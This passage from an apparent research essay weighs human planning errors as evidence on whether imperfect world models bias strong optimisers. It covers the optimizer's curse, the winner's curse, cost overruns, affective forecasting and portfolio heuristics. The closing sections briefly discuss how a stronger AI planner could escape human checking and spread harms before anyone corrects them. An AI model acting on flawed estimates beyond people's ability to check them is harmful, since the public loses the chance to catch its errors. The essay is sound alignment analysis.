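Huys and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to stop searching after a large loss and after any other move. Of the 46 people, 40 were more likely to stop after a large loss. This tendency was about as strong in the groups that earned less because of it as in the group that didn't.

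Limited search probably explains these choices better than an unusual goal, such as avoiding losses almost regardless of the gains that follow. People did weight losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but with that weighting the sequence above is still worth 140 − 98 = 42, so a person who looked past the loss would usually accept it. Problems of different lengths provide better evidence. In a three-move problem, people accepted an early large loss to reach the gain behind it. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain, although their goal presumably hadn't changed.

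The volunteers also sometimes entered a box when doing so could only lead to a loss. Entering this box lost them 20 but usually opened the way to the largest gain. With at least two moves left, they rightly entered it 90% of the time. With one move left, no gain could follow and the other key would have earned 20, yet they still entered it about 40% of the time because they had become attracted to the box itself. *Models of morality* describes a related shortcut, in which people judge an action by how well it has turned out before, without predicting what it will do now. This needs little computation but goes wrong when circumstances change.

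Neither habit disappeared when it began to worsen people's results. But the sessions lasted only an hour and a half, so they can't show how longer practice would affect these habits.

### When the best-looking option disappoints

People are also subject to the optimizer's curse. J. Richard Harrison and James March argued in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984) that managers who choose the best-looking of several uncertain projects should expect to be disappointed, even if every forecast is unbiased. Their disappointment alone doesn't show that they chose badly.

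Managers can correct their forecasts by keeping a record of them and comparing them with the results. It is harder to learn whether they chose the right projects, because they never find out how the rejected ones would have gone.

In an auction, the same effect can cost the winner money. If an oil field is worth about the same to every firm, the firm that most overestimates its value tends to bid highest. Economists now call this the winner's curse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, used it in 1971 to explain why firms had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico.

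Max Bazerman and William Samuelson reproduced the winner's curse in classrooms in 1983. Students bid for jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. Their average guess was $5.13, below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The highest bidders tended to be students who had overestimated the value, so winners overpaid by $2.01 on average. The loss also depends on a mistaken model, since bidders who understood that winning is a sign of having guessed too high would bid less.

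Bidders learn from experience, but what they learn may not carry over to larger auctions. In laboratory auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1986, experienced bidders made a profit in groups of three or four and lost money in groups of six or seven. They seem to have learned to bid cautiously without learning why. If the bidders' errors are normal and independent, the highest guess is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three bidders and 1.35 with seven. A discount that people learn in small groups is therefore too small for large ones. Similarly, an agent that learned how much to discount its best-looking plan while comparing a few plans could discount too little when it compares many more.

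### Projects that run over budget

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2002) compared the predicted and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten cost more than predicted. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not become more accurate over the previous 70 years.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the promoters of these projects lied. They argue that honest forecasters would err in both directions and would have learned from decades of results, whereas a promoter who wants approval gains from a low estimate. If so, the cause is a wrong goal, because the forecaster's goal differs from that of the public, which pays for the project.

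Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described how people can reach the same result honestly, through what they called the planning fallacy. People picture how their own project will unfold and neglect how similar projects have gone. Their world model is wrong because it omits delays, much as the person in the maze leaves out obstacles, so they underestimate the cost.

Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013 that selection can produce overruns too. Suppose an agency picks the best-looking of six proposals, and errors in the estimated costs vary as much as the proposals' true merits do. If all these quantities are independent and normally distributed, the agency will underestimate the winner's cost six times out of seven, even if nobody lies. The lack of improvement over 70 years doesn't prove deception either, because selection produces new overruns in every round of choices unless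 somebody adjusts the estimates. Researchers would also need good cost estimates for rejected projects to find out how much selection contributes.

Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, addresses both honest explanations for overruns. Planners look up how far similar projects overran and raise their estimate accordingly. This resembles shrinkage, with past projects supplying the prior. Britain's Department for Transport adopted a version of it in 2004. A team that builds one railway gets little feedback it can use on the next, so the correction depended on researchers who collected results from hundreds of projects.

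### Mistakes about one's own feelings

People can also get what they planned for and find that they misjudged how much they would like it. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call predictions about one's own feelings affective forecasts. They have found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them. In a study they published with colleagues in 1998, assistant professors expected being refused tenure, a permanent post, to make them much less happy for several years. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

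Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, found a similar mistake in gambling. People predicted that a loss would affect them more than a gain of the same size, but when they gambled, losing affected them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would rationalise a loss and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. Some apparent preferences, such as a strong dislike of losses, may therefore come from people's false beliefs about themselves.

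Of all the human errors here, this comes closest to an error in the utility function. If a person's goal is to feel well, their future feelings are facts about the world, and a wrong forecast is an error in the world model. But people often judge an imagined outcome by how they expect to feel about it, so the forecast does the work of a utility function and a mistake in it changes which plan looks best. (Somebody who wants tenure for other reasons, such as the freedom to choose research topics, may be right to pursue it even if it won't make them happier.)

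Experience often doesn't correct these errors quickly, even though people discover how they feel after every such forecast. One reason may be that people remember an experience as closer to their prediction than it was. Holidaymakers who had overestimated how much they would enjoy a cycling trip later reported that their enjoyment had matched their expectations. People who misremember in this way see no error to learn from. This bias also weakens the claim that imperfect models work fine for people, since the evidence for that claim comes partly from people's memories.

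### Simple rules against optimisation

Sometimes people do better by not optimising at all. Investment is a good test because the goal is fairly clear and the results are numbers. In the portfolio theory of the economist Harry Markowitz, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the best mix. The estimates are poor even with years of data. Suppose an asset earns 0.5% a month more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. After ten years, the standard error of its estimated average return is 0.46%, nearly as large as the return itself. An investor who follows the calculation then puts too much money into assets whose returns they have overestimated. In 1989 the finance researcher Richard Michaud called programs that do this calculation "estimation-error maximizers".

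In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 ways of optimising a portfolio against splitting the money equally among all assets. None of the 14 consistently beat the equal split across seven sets of data. They calculated that, in a market like US shares, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors usually estimate returns from 60 or 120 months of data.

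Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem was the inputs. Returns over the past five or ten years predict future returns poorly, and they found that optimised portfolios generally did better than equally weighted ones when the forecasts were more sensible. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou showed in 2011 that mixing an optimised portfolio with the equal split, which works much like shrinkage, usually improves on both.

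Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton make a more general case for simple rules in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, but with little data its predictions change a great deal from one sample to the next. A simple rule may be wrong in the same way every time and still have a smaller total error. One of their examples is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two options scores higher on some measure. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might first check whether only one has a team in the top football league, and consider other clues only if that doesn't settle it. Across 20 tasks that Jean Czerlinski and colleagues tested in 1999, multiple regression got 77% of the known cases right and take-the-best got 75%, but on new cases take-the-best got 71% right and regression got 68%.

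This basic kind of regression is a weak benchmark. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that take-the-best is equivalent to a form of Bayesian regression with an infinitely strong prior. In their tests, priors of moderate strength predicted best. People who use simple rules therefore do well compared with a method that relies too heavily on its data, but a method that weights each piece of information appropriately can do better.

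These results help to explain how people manage with poor models, since a rule that ignores noisy estimates can't exploit their errors. They also count against the view that approximation errors are harmless to an optimiser. In DeMiguel and colleagues' comparison, the investor had the same goal and data with or without optimising, and optimising often gave no better result. The optimised portfolios were still only poor ways of making money, and did not serve some other goal well.

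### What a stronger planner would keep

People show that useful steering doesn't require an exact world model, but they are much weaker evidence about strong optimisation, which was TekhneMakre's concern. A person playing four-in-a-row looks perhaps five moves ahead along a few lines, while Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. If a consistent lean counts as bias, people's errors also count against Cannell's stronger claim that imperfect models and planning cannot bias an agent. Volunteers in all three groups stopped searching at large losses, and project costs have exceeded estimates for decades. But the volunteers accepted the same loss in a shorter problem, which shows that they were not competently pursuing another goal.

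People avoid much of the optimizer's curse because they compare few options. A stronger planner, by definition, compares more, so it loses this protection. It could compensate by discounting its estimates more heavily, but Kagel and Levin's bidders show that a correction that works for a few options can fail for more.

People also stay near plans they have tried, partly because habits save effort. More search makes unfamiliar plans easier to find, so an agent keeps this protection only if its designers build it in, as Kieto did with the anchor in the battle game.

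Whether repeated feedback still works depends more on the task than on the planner's strength. A robot that grasps a thousand boxes gets a thousand corrections, however much its planner searches. People who build railways get far less useful feedback, because each railway is large, slow to build and different from the last. If people use a stronger planner mainly for projects like these, it will get feedback as rarely as they do, and an early mistake may be much larger.

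People can correct each other's planning mistakes because no one understands the world far better than everyone else. Colleagues can spot a bad estimate, and rivals can outbid an overcautious firm. But people may be unable to check the plans of a much more capable agent, even if it doesn't try to mislead them.

Cannell's best reply is that a stronger planner would also have a better model. *General agents need world models* argues that agents need increasingly accurate world models as they become more capable. If so, an agent that reliably achieves difficult goals would have smaller errors than people do, at least about whatever those goals depend on. But this argument assumes an agent that already succeeds. It doesn't show that an agent with a mediocre model will succeed once it has more computation, and in best-of-N sampling, extra search alone can make the result worse.

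Humanity as a whole, arguably the fair comparison, searches far more widely than any individual and has not come to ruin, but it has made serious mistakes that took a long time to correct. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons in 1928 as refrigerants that were neither toxic nor flammable. They were right about both properties, but no one's model included the effect on the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987. The goal was sound and the correction came in time, but it took 59 years and depended on the damage being slow and on independent scientists looking for it. A planner that spread a new chemical around the world within a year would leave other people much less time to find what its model had missed.
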